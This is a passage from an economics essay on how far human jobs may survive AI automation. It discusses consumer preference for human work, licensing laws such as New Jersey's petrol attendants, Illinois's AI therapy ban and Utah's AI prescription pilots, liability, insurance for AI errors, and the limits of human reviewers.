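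The extra labor was expensive at first. Starbucks reported that its North American operating margin fell from 18.0% to 11.6% in the year to March 2025, and gave added labor as one of the main reasons. Customers came back later, and US transactions grew in the last quarter of 2025 for the first time in two years (Starbucks, *Q1 Comparable Store Sales Accelerate to 4% Globally and in the U.S.*). In early 2026, visits rose among customers at all income levels (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘A little touch of luxury, it goes a long way’*). By the third quarter of 2026, US same-store sales were 7.7% higher than a year earlier (Durbin, 2026, *Starbucks says US sales remain a bright spot*). Worldwide, most of the growth came from customers spending more per visit. The average bill rose 5.2%, while transactions rose only 1.8% (Xinhua, 2026, *Starbucks Q4 revenue falls 4.5 pct, net income surges 408.8 pct*).

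It is hard to say how much of this recovery is due to the baristas. Starbucks changed its menu, advertising and seating at about the same time, and Durbin reports that it closed 627 stores in North America and Europe in September 2025. Closing a weak store can send its customers to a stronger one nearby. Testing demand for human baristas would require offering customers the same coffee, at the same speed, from a person and from a robot.

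The jobs are not necessarily good either. In November 2025, more than 1,000 union baristas went on strike for more staff and enough hours to qualify for benefits.

### From farms to services

Imas bases his general argument on the history of farming. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2% are today. People eat more than they did then, but machines made food so cheap that it takes a much smaller share of their income. They spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services, and workers moved into those industries. Imas expects AI to make most other products cheaper in the same way, so that they also take a smaller share of people's income.

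Suppose a household spends $70,000 a year on things AI can make and $30,000 on human services. If AI cuts the price of the first group by 90%, the household can buy the same things for $7,000 and has $63,000 left over. It could spend this on more machine-made goods or more human services, and how many jobs remain for people depends on which it chooses.

Imas thinks a lot of the money will go to human services, because people want different things as they get richer. He cites a 2021 study in which Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attribute more than three-quarters of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. The top fifth of American households by income spend about 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and the gap is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

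If everyone wants more human services, the price of those services will rise, because the number of people who can provide them is limited. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease and usually treat it as a problem for people who pay for schools or hospitals. Imas points out that here it would be an advantage, since higher prices mean more income for the people who provide the services.

Demand for food leveled off because people can eat only so much. Imas thinks demand for human services is harder to satisfy because people want what others can't have. In his experiments with Kristóf Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group couldn't get it.

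This part of the argument is incomplete, because a taste for exclusive things creates jobs only if people find human work more exclusive than the alternatives. A house with a sea view is exclusive too, but it employs hardly anyone. Restaurants and schools use a lot of labor today because nothing else can do the work, so the spending data don't show whether rich families want human cooks and teachers or just good food and a good education.

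### What buyers pay when they know who made it

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested the link between human work and exclusivity by asking people to bid real money for art prints. Human-made prints gained 44% in value when there was only one copy instead of many, and AI-made prints gained 21%. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Imas describes the result slightly differently, saying that the number of copies made no difference to the price of the AI print, and that when there was only one copy, bidders valued the human-made print much more highly.

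Other studies of art have mostly had similar results. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports experiments in which people rated work as more valuable when it was described as human-made than when it was described as AI-made. In five studies summarized by Columbia Business School, art labeled as AI-made evoked less awe and empathy. The label seems to matter more than the picture, since people generally could not tell which half of 28 images was AI-generated when researchers tested them before another experiment, even when they felt sure they could, according to Columbia Business School.

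A seller could therefore pass off AI work as human. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues for a verification system, because people can charge extra for human work only if buyers can be sure that a human did it. It also acknowledges that Cara, an artists' portfolio site that bans AI-generated submissions, is not yet evidence of a lasting price premium.

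Surveys suggest that such a premium would be common. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. But they did not have to actually pay, and the largest of these experiments with real money found no premium.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a small market for computer games with 1,025 Americans. Designers started from a basic black-and-white game and improved it by sending three rounds of messages to an AI coding agent, testing the game between rounds. For comparison, an AI sent the same agent a single message and could not test the result. Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play the new game instead of the basic one. A random price decided whether they bought it, so they had no reason to misstate its value to them.

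In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people. A later study included games by 180 professionals, such as game developers and graphic designers, and these also fetched less than the AI's.

Knowing who had designed a game made almost no difference to what buyers paid. Across both studies with buyers, the AI's games sold for 6.8 cents more than the human games when buyers did not know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. That 0.8-cent difference is far too small to be statistically significant. Buyers who did not know the designer could not guess, giving the AI's games a 59.3% chance of being human-designed and the human games 58.2%. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive the money did not help the human games.

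This is strong evidence against a general preference for human work, but it has limits. The human designers also used AI, so buyers could not choose a game made entirely by humans. Each game cost less than a dollar and provided about a minute of play. Conlon and Schwardmann note that buyers might prefer a human's work when they and the designer know each other, even if a label doesn't create that preference. Games also only have to be fun, whereas a picture on the wall may remind its owner of the artist.

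Games and pictures are a poor guide to nursing, teaching or therapy, which employ far more people. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs are relational. He proposes asking people how much they would pay for a service if machines did all of it, and how much if a person did one particular part.

### A labor share of 21%

Suppose people spend 30% of all income on services from human providers, wages make up 70% of the cost of those services, and machines make everything else without any labor. Labor's share of income is then 30% × 70%, or 21%.

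That is well under half of the current 52.7% in American business. If total income and the number of workers stayed the same, average pay would drop from $38.10 an hour to about $15. The economy would have to grow about 2.5-fold to restore average pay. This would be partial displacement. If the economy grew much more than that, workers could be better off than they are now.

The calculation assumes that everyone spends 30% of their income on human services, including the owners of AI, who would have 79% of all income. Patel raises the problem that money leaves the human economy whenever people buy something machine-made, because machines don't buy human services. The money returns only if the owners spend it on those services. The table shows what happens if workers still spend 30% of their income on human services and owners spend a smaller share.

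| Share of income that owners spend on human services | Labor share | Growth needed to keep total pay unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 2.5-fold |
| 15% | 12% | 4.5-fold |
| 5% | 4% | 12-fold |
| 1% | 0.9% | 60-fold |

Most of this demand depends on how much the owners of AI spend, which depends partly on how many owners there are. A hundred people who each own a billionth of the world's AI would probably hire more tutors than one person who owns as much as all of them combined. Imas also warns that his argument works less well for developing countries, many of which earn their income by producing standardized goods for richer ones.

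### Many providers or a few stars

The same labor share can support many decent incomes or a few enormous ones. Suppose 10,000 live performers earn a total of $1 billion a year from audiences. If they split it evenly, each earns $100,000. If ten stars earn $60 million each, the other 9,990 earn about $40,000 each.

Stars do best where one person can serve millions of customers, as a singer does with a recording. A therapist who sees 25 clients a week has to leave the rest to other therapists, however good she is. Most of the jobs Imas has in mind also limit how many people one worker can serve. He includes education, care, hospitality, therapy and local services, which together employ nearly 50 million Americans and make up about 30% of all US jobs. "You don't need to be Picasso," he writes in reply to the complaint that not everyone can be an artist.

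But 50 million is the number of people who work in these sectors, not the number whose customers would insist on a human. In Imas's example, a doctor fills in insurance forms and calls drug companies as well as talking to patients. Imas argues that if AI did the rest of the job, patients might still pay for a person to explain the diagnosis and offer support. If talking to patients now takes up a third of a doctor's time, a hospital would need only a third as many doctors, unless demand grew to match, as with radiologists and scans.

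Pay could also be low even if customers strongly prefer people. The family in the first example would pay up to $32 an hour for a human tutor, but if ten displaced office workers compete for the job, the fee will be close to the lowest any of them will accept. The family then gets most of the benefit of its preference for a human.

### New things to buy

Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, doubts that how the rich spend today shows how everyone will spend in the future. In a comment on Imas's essay, he points out that the rich have spent more than the poor on handmade goods and human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet the share of income they spend on performers is still close to zero. He argues that this is because inventors kept coming up with new things to buy.

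Trammell gave Patel the example of a Mongolian in the distant past trying to predict the effects of automation. If she thought only of the goods she knew, she might expect her descendants to have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and to spend the rest of their money on singers. She would not have thought of cars or telephones. Similarly, the household with $63,000 left over might spend it on drugs and entertainment that AI has yet to invent.

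Imas replies that performers are the wrong example, because his relational sector also includes schools, hospitals and cafés. He adds that rich people today still choose human services even though, unlike medieval lords, they can buy cheap machine-made alternatives to almost anything.

Trammell has the stronger argument as far as prediction goes. Rich people today can choose only among things that already exist, so their choices can't show what they would buy if AI offered something better. Imas is right that performers are too narrow a category, but the broader category helps his case only if customers care whether their teacher or nurse is human, and nobody has measured that.

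### Owners who would rather own more machines

The richest people may not spend much on anything. Patel observes that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares, which pay for more data centers. Trammell adds that people who never tire of accumulating capital save more than everyone else, so they eventually own nearly all of it.

Suppose two owners start with $1 billion each and earn 10% a year. One spends 8% of her wealth every year on human services and reinvests the other 2%. The second spends 1% on machine-made goods and reinvests 9%. In the first year, spending on human services is $80 million, or 40% of the pair's combined income of $200 million. After 50 years, the first owner has $2.7 billion and the second has $74 billion, and spending on human services is only about 3% of their combined income.

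Imas answered that rich people have historically wanted admiration as well as money, and have spent money to be admired. They also die, and their heirs or foundations spend the fortune. If capital became so plentiful that its returns fell, owners would have less reason to save. These points are reasonable for most rich people, but Trammell's argument needs only a few exceptions, especially if they live much longer or can set up trusts that keep reinvesting. Imas said he had no answer to that.

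Accumulation threatens the labor share more than it threatens pay. In the example, spending on human services rises from $80 million to about $215 million a year, even as its share of income falls sharply. The people who provide those services can therefore be better off, if the second owner's machines do not raise the price of land and energy too much.

### Superhuman therapists and human athletes

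In Restrepo's model, a preference for human providers increases the compute needed to replace them, but only to a finite amount. A client may prefer a human therapist to an equally good AI and still switch to a superhuman one. Suppose she would pay $30 more per session for the human if both were equally good, and a session with the superhuman AI costs $2. If the AI's better results are worth $10 a session to her, the human can charge up to $22. If they are worth $50, she would choose the AI even if the human worked for free.

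Human-level AI does not have to be that good, so therapists would lose this protection only as AI improved further. But the preference for a human could also weaken. Many people have never had a serious conversation with an AI about their problems, and they may feel differently once they have. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, amateur designers expected their own games to beat the AI's by 9 cents, and professionals expected 17 cents. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before they had played its game. The designers were judging quality, not whether they wanted a human, but the result shows how quickly experience can change beliefs about AI.

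Imas suggested to Patel that evolution would preserve the preference for humans, because people who are happy with AI companionship are less likely to find a partner and have children. Even if that is true, evolution works over many generations, which would be too slow to sustain demand for today's therapists.

Sport is the clearest example of work that AI cannot take over. A motorcycle is much faster than any sprinter, and chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for about two decades, but people still watch sprinters and follow Magnus Carlsen. The audience is paying to see what a human can do, so a better machine is not a substitute. In Restrepo's terms, no finite amount of compute can replace an hour of an athlete's work, so his conclusion that wages stop growing does not apply to athletes. Their pay could keep rising with their fans' incomes.

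If a large part of the economy worked like sport, labor could keep a substantial share of income forever. But most patients see a doctor to get well, and most people who hire a plumber want the leak fixed. Even in sport, the preference for human providers covers only some of the work. Conlon and Schwardmann list umpiring among the tasks that organizations already give to AI.

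## Laws that require a human: prescriptions, therapy and petrol pumps

A law can keep people in work even when customers do not care who does the job. If only a licensed doctor may renew a prescription, patients have to pay a doctor to do it, however well and cheaply software could.

A little over a fifth of employed Americans hold a license, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the share in the European Union is similar. If all the licensed Americans kept their jobs and everyone else lost theirs, the share of adults with a job would fall from 59.3% to about one in eight. Existing licenses alone could not keep most people in work, although legislators could create new ones.

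### How a license holds up pay

Without a law requiring a human, the cost of an AI limits what a person can charge for the same work. Doctronic, a health company, charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor, according to its proposal in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In a Utah pilot, its AI renews a prescription for $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A patient who needs only a renewal would presumably choose the AI. If the law rules that out, she pays the $39 or goes without her medicine, so the law preserves doctors' income only to the extent that patients still pay.

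In the two-good example with 4,000 AI-hours a day, a ban on AI repairs would nearly triple a repairer's pay but cut total output by more than 98%. Output falls this much because every report needs a repair to go with it. A ban on AI in a less essential job would reduce output far less.

### New Jersey's gas attendants

New Jersey is the only state that forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline. Attendants may let only other attendants dispense fuel, according to the rule as printed in Counsel Stack's *New Jersey Statutes* (2026). The legislature first banned self-service in 1949 because it worried about the safety of consumers handling gasoline (Kell, 2015).

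A state senator tried to repeal the ban with the *Motor Fuels Self Service Dispensing Act* (New Jersey Legislature, 1988), but in 1989 the legislature passed a new ban instead. Its stated reasons, in Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023), include the risk of fire and the difficulty cashiers have in watching customers at the pumps. The legislature also argued that self-service was unfair to elderly and disabled drivers and pressured poorer drivers to accept the inconvenience and danger of pumping their own gas. LegiScan's *NJ A811*, a 2016 bill defending the ban, added the interests of small independent dealers. These dealers gain from the ban if it keeps out larger competitors, and in July 2026 the radio host Jeff Deminski complained in *More Buc-ee’s opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason* (Deminski, 2026) that it was keeping a Texas chain of travel stops out of the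 state.

New Jersey's ban on self-service gas probably supports several thousand jobs. If the state has 2,500 gas stations and each keeps one attendant on duty for 16 hours a day, that makes about 7,000 full-time jobs, in a state with more than four million workers. Drivers may barely notice the cost, since an attendant who costs $20 an hour and fills 20 cars an hour adds $1 to each fill.

Petrol attendants' jobs are unlikely to pay well, however secure they are. An attendant needs only instruction, one supervised working day and a test, so almost any displaced worker could compete for the job. Therapists need years of training, which keeps competitors out for much longer. A law that excludes machines guarantees that a job exists, but the pay depends largely on how hard it is for other people to qualify. Long training also limits how many displaced workers the law can help.

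### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois has restricted AI therapy since August 2025. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, only a licensed professional may provide therapy to the public, and the state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes. An AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, but it may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect a client's emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients.

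Representative Bob Morgan and Senator Ram Villivalam were the bill's lead sponsors, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it. The act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". A description quoted in National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) adds a second aim, protecting the jobs of the state's "thousands of qualified behavioral health providers".

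The law protects therapists' hours as well as their jobs, because it requires a person to conduct the sessions. A therapist with 25 clients a week can save time on paperwork, but she still has to hold 25 sessions. The law has no expiry date and sets no standard that an AI could meet to qualify.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah's legislature, by contrast, created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, which can temporarily waive rules for a company that wants to test an AI. In October 2025 the office agreed to let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions, and the service opened in January 2026. The AI asks patients about side effects, allergies and other drugs, then either renews an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment or handle controlled substances.

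The state's licensing division promised not to enforce its unlicensed-practice rules against the company. It made a similar promise to doctors who are named as the prescriber on these renewals but don't deal with the patient. A prescription can therefore still carry a doctor's name when the doctor no longer does the work.

Doctronic argued for the pilot by saying that all but five of Utah's counties are at least partly short of primary care doctors, and that refills take up a lot of doctors' time. The state's Department of Commerce backed the pilot, but most of the doctors on the medical licensing board did not. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the program. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that they were worried about side effects and drug interactions. The board's head said that he and his colleagues had learned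 of the program from the news.

The state refused, pointing out in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. Doctors were still checking every renewal in July. The 12-month agreement allows one extension of up to another 12 months, so the pilot must end by October 2027.

Utah has since gone further. In October 2026 Nolla Health began offering first prescriptions from an AI for acne creams, from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), human review will shrink in stages. A doctor approves each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews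 them daily. After that, doctors check only a weekly sample. The state has also approved two more pilots, for refills and pelvic floor therapy. *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the medical board, mentions about 40 further proposals.

None of these pilots reserves work for people, and the jobs at stake are hard to count. The pilots affect a few of doctors' tasks, for a small number of patients in one state.

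### Other states, other countries and the law

Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. But states can waive only their own laws. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device, which could require permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration. Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had asked for that permission.

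American states also forbid practicing law without a license. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, had broken this rule. Within months the Texas legislature exempted software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay to pay $193,000 over misleading advertising of its "robot lawyer". The FTC did not decide whether an AI may practice law.

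England reserves much less legal work for lawyers. A person needs authorization to conduct litigation, for example, but anyone may give general legal advice, including a company that uses AI. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorized Garfield, a firm whose AI helps businesses recover small debts through the courts. Named solicitors are accountable for its work. The firm meets the authorization requirement with a few lawyers, while software does most of the work clients pay for.

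### Ways around the rule

Customers can often get a service where the rule does not apply. In old hearing testimony held by the New Jersey State Library, an opponent of the state's ban on self-service gasoline reported that 55% of residents had pumped their own gas elsewhere and 22% had done so illegally in New Jersey. Avoiding a ban on AI therapy is easier, because someone in Chicago can open a browser and discuss her anxiety with a chatbot without crossing a state line. Illinois can fine a company that offers AI therapy, though perhaps not easily if the company is abroad, and the act sets no penalty for the client.

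Exemptions also weaken such rules. The Illinois act does not apply to religious counseling, peer support, or self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. It is unclear whether a chatbot could count as self-help, but companies have a reason to describe their products that way. Clients can also avoid the need for a licensed professional by doing the work themselves with an AI's help. A tenant who represents herself in court needs no license, even if an AI drafted every document she files.

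A state can also shift work to people with a license that requires less training. Utah is testing whether dental hygienists with an AI tool can make certain diagnoses without a dentist, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time".

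The greatest threat to licensed work is probably that one person can supervise many AIs. Dinsmore describes a plan in which doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% of renewals after that. If each check takes three minutes, a doctor would need 50 hours to check all of 1,000 renewals but five hours to check 10% of them. Patients would then have to request ten times as many renewals to keep the same number of doctors busy. Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, expects AI to let each doctor manage thousands more patients.

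Pay would fall too. If the law requires a doctor's approval but any of thousands of doctors can give it, they will compete for the few hours of work left, and most of the money patients pay will go to the company that owns the AI. A cap on the number of cases per doctor would prevent this but make the service more expensive. How much work a license preserves therefore depends on which tasks the law reserves for humans. The Illinois act protects far more hours by requiring a human to conduct the conversation than it would by requiring only a human signature on the treatment plan.

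### Protecting the public or the profession

Supporters of licensing argue that patients cannot judge a treatment before they receive it, and that a bad treatment can do permanent harm. A license shows that someone has checked the provider's training, and the state can revoke the license.

The evidence from Utah is too thin to dismiss this concern. About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, though outside testers had found that people could misuse the system. Even if doctors found no serious errors in the first 250 renewals of a drug, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1.2%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb, which would be alarming for a routine refill.

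Utah also compares how often doctors disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. According to the state's slides, the two rates are about the same. This is a reasonable test of whether the AI behaves like a doctor, but it cannot show that the AI is safer than one, because it counts a mistake they both make as a success and counts against the AI when the AI is right and the doctor is wrong. To show that the AI is safer, the state would have to follow what happens to patients.

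Critics see licensing as a way for people already in an occupation to keep out competitors and charge more. Illinois's open reference to jobs and New Jersey's appeal to the interests of small dealers support this view. But a law can protect the public too. A ban on chatbot therapy can protect therapists' incomes and also some people in a crisis, for whom chatbots may well be dangerous.

A better test of a law's purpose is whether it would let a safe machine do the work. Utah's slides suggest one model, in which an AI would go through federal evaluation, a monitored "digital residency" and continuing enforcement, much as a doctor does. Illinois and New Jersey offer no such route, so whatever their legislators intended, their laws would still reserve the work for people if machines became safe.

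### How long such laws last

Past laws that required a person, or kept a machine out, have lasted anywhere from a few months to several decades.

| Law | Began | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas ruling against legal software | 1999 | 1999 | Months |
| British rule that a person walk ahead of a motor vehicle | 1865 | 1896 (light vehicles) | 31 years |
| Oregon ban on self-service gasoline | 1951 | 2023 | 72 years |
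| New Jersey ban on self-service gasoline | 1949 | Still in force | 77 years so far |

New Jersey is a misleading example on its own, because many other states once had similar bans and have since dropped them. By 2015 only New Jersey and Oregon still had one, and News 12 (2025) reports that New Jersey is now the last.

But evidence of safety does not seem to be enough to end such a law. Self-service already made up 80% of gasoline sales nationwide at the time of the old hearing, so legislators could draw on plenty of experience from other states. In 2022, 14 legislators from both parties sponsored a bill that described the ban as costly and without significant safety benefits. The bill went to a committee, and BillTrack50 (2022) records no action after that. In 2025, State Senator Jon Bramnick proposed letting drivers choose to pump their own gas, but the ban was still in force in July 2026.

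Governments can also relax such laws without proof of safety. Utah began waiving its rules before it had robust evidence that AI prescribing helped patients, largely because doctors were scarce and refills were a nuisance.

How much the rule burdens people probably matters more. Few drivers would change their vote over an extra dollar for a tank of gas, and some people like the service. The British rule held motor vehicles to walking pace, which made them nearly useless for passengers, and Parliament dropped the rule for light vehicles once cars became practical. By this reasoning, bans on AI will last longest in small, cheap services and come under much more pressure in medicine, where a ban could cost patients a great deal of money or, if AI becomes clearly better than doctors, lead to avoidable deaths.

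People who lose their wages to mass displacement would be especially keen on $4 prescriptions, but they might also support laws that reserve jobs for humans. License holders and their families are already a large group of voters, and each has far more to lose from repeal than any one patient has to gain.

Legislators rarely repeal a license outright. The economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in about 40 years in which an American state stopped licensing an occupation. Legislators are more likely to keep the license and loosen the rules on supervision, as Utah is doing. The number of licensed doctors could then hold steady for years while the amount of work that requires a doctor shrinks.

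## Liability: who answers when an AI makes a mistake

Even where no law requires a human, a firm may keep one because someone has to answer for mistakes. If an AI files a wrong tax return, the client will want compensation and may want someone fired, but the AI has no money, job or license to lose.

### The Air Canada chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. According to the chatbot, passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, but Air Canada refused a refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

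In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

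The ruling made the company responsible for its AI, which gives companies a reason to prevent mistakes but not necessarily to employ people. An airline might find it cheaper to pay C$812 occasionally than to have staff check every answer.

Professionals have more to lose. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, sanctioned three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow in *Johnson v. Dunn*. One had used ChatGPT to add citations to two filings, and the citations were invented. The other two had not used it, but their names were on the filings and they had not checked the citations either. The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar for possible discipline. She did not sanction the firm, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such errors.

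Imas thinks the need for accountability will slow automation. He told Patel that companies that hire a lawyer also want "some entity to back up the product" and somebody they can fire. Both are reasons to keep a human that don't depend on the quality of her work.

The reasons for having a human answer for an AI's mistakes are weaker than they first appear, because a company can meet most of them. A client who has lost millions is better off suing a company or its insurer than an individual who could never pay. Clients can also stop using an AI and switch to another supplier. But a company can't easily replace a person who has a strong reason to be careful because a mistake could end her career.

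### One signature for 200 files

Suppose an accountant prepares 10 files in a 40-hour week, or one every four hours. Her firm then has an AI prepare the files, and she reviews and signs 200 a week, spending 12 minutes on each. Those 200 files used to require 20 accountants and now require one. An accountant still signs every file, but 95% of the jobs are gone unless demand for files grows, and it would have to grow 20-fold to save them all. If she costs the firm $50 an hour, the labor cost of a file has dropped from $200 to $10.

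Her pay might rise because she is taking on much more risk. If 1% of files contain a serious mistake, she used to be responsible for about five a year. Now the files she reviews contain 100, and if she catches 60 of them, she still signs off on the other 40. But her 19 former colleagues are also qualified to sign, and competition from them could keep her pay down.

Liability therefore seems much more likely to keep a human signing off on the work than to preserve jobs, as with the licensed doctors who supervise AI prescriptions. Whether a firm keeps even its last accountant depends partly on whether it can insure the AI instead.

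### Insurers and AI

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered losses from AI because they didn't exclude them. Lawyers call this "silent AI", and Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that it is ending. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI. A year later, insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings for such exclusions, and 2,369 were in force, according to a count by the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, cited by Rosanes (2026) in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Regulators have rejected fewer than 1% of AI exclusions, according to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

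These figures probably overstate how much cover has disappeared. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not add it to any policy. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expects nobody to know how common the exclusions are until customers renew. In September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI (*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, Rosanes, 2026). Insurers that cover cyberattacks are mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than excluding it (*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, Claims Journal, 2026), and some British insurers are adding explicit cover (*UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, Law360).

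Insurance exclusions for AI do little to protect the jobs of people who review its work. The broadest standard exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise out of generative AI. A contractor who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project, even if a person had checked the estimate. To stay covered, the contractor would have to avoid AI altogether or find separate cover.

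Insurers worry about AI partly because its mistakes can happen all at once. In Lyons's example, one badly calibrated camera system on a production line passes a whole run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 accounting firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim. If their mistakes are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, or $1 million. If all the firms use the same AI and its failures hit every firm at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of losing $100 million. The average loss is the same, but the insurer has to charge more because it needs enough money to cover a bad year.

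Several companies now sell insurance for AI anyway. In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. In one of its examples, a bookkeeping firm's AI files clients' tax returns using outdated rates, without human review, and the clients sue the firm over the penalties. When assessing a business, Cowbell considers how much authority the AI has and how closely the business monitors it (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). A firm that keeps a human reviewer might therefore pay less for its insurance.

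Others are trying to make the reviewer unnecessary. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests AI agents and prices insurance by how safe they are (Fortune, 2025). ElevenLabs, which put its voice agents through 5,835 of these tests, advertises that customers can insure them "just like any other employee". The startup Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad decisions and cover the remaining risk itself (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). Insurers are still partly guessing at prices because there have been few claims to learn from.

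### Checking or insuring

A human check prevents an expected loss of:

p × d × L

Here p is the share of files with a serious mistake, d is the share of those mistakes that the reviewer catches, and L is the cost of a mistake that gets through. Suppose a mistake costs $5,000 and the accountant catches 60% of them. The 60% is a reasonable guess, since students working alone caught about 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet in a 1999 experiment by Raymond Panko. If 1% of files contain a serious mistake, her check costs $10 a file and prevents an expected loss of $30.

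The firm could also insure against the AI's mistakes and skip the human check. Suppose the insurer charges 1.5 times the expected loss and lowers its price if a person checks the files.

| Files with a serious mistake | Insurance only, per file | Check and insurance, per file |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $75 | $40 |
| 0.5% | $37.50 | $25 |
| 0.2% | $15 | $16 |
| 0.1% | $7.50 | $13 |

Once the AI makes mistakes in fewer than about 0.22% of files, it is cheaper to dismiss the accountant and insure the AI. If the insurer charged three times the expected loss, the threshold would be half as high. A small firm that could not get insurance might keep the accountant even longer, because one bad year could bankrupt it.

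The cost of a mistake matters much more. If each mistake cost $500,000, as a serious medical error might, the check would be worth paying for until only about one file in 45,000 contained one. This is a reason to expect human review to last longer in hospitals than in bookkeeping.

But human-level AI can also check the work. By definition, a second AI would review a file as well as a typical accountant, and if a review cost 10 cents, the firm could run several for less than a dollar. The AIs might all miss the same kinds of mistakes, which would be a good reason to keep a human. Otherwise, the firm would be paying the accountant $10 mostly to take responsibility for mistakes.

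### Does the signer check anything?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

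One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They made serious errors and received much of the blame. Elish points out that automation had also left pilots with little practice for this situation.

Her description fits the accountant with 200 files much better than the Alabama lawyers, who could have looked up the citations themselves. The accountant can't redo four hours of work in 12 minutes, so she has to trust most of what the AI produces, even though her name is on all of it.

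There is good evidence that people are poor at catching an AI's mistakes. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%. These radiologists could see the whole image and were capable of reading it without help, so the wrong suggestions seem to have misled them.

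Reviewers may also miss a larger share of mistakes as the AI makes fewer of them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Volunteers in a laboratory have less at stake than an accountant who could lose her license, so the effect on her might be smaller. But if her catch rate dropped from 60% to 40% as mistakes became rarer, her check would stop being worthwhile once the AI's error rate fell below 0.33%, instead of 0.22%.

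This gets worse as the volume of work grows. At the software company that doubled its pull requests, human reviewers commented on a much smaller share of them than before.

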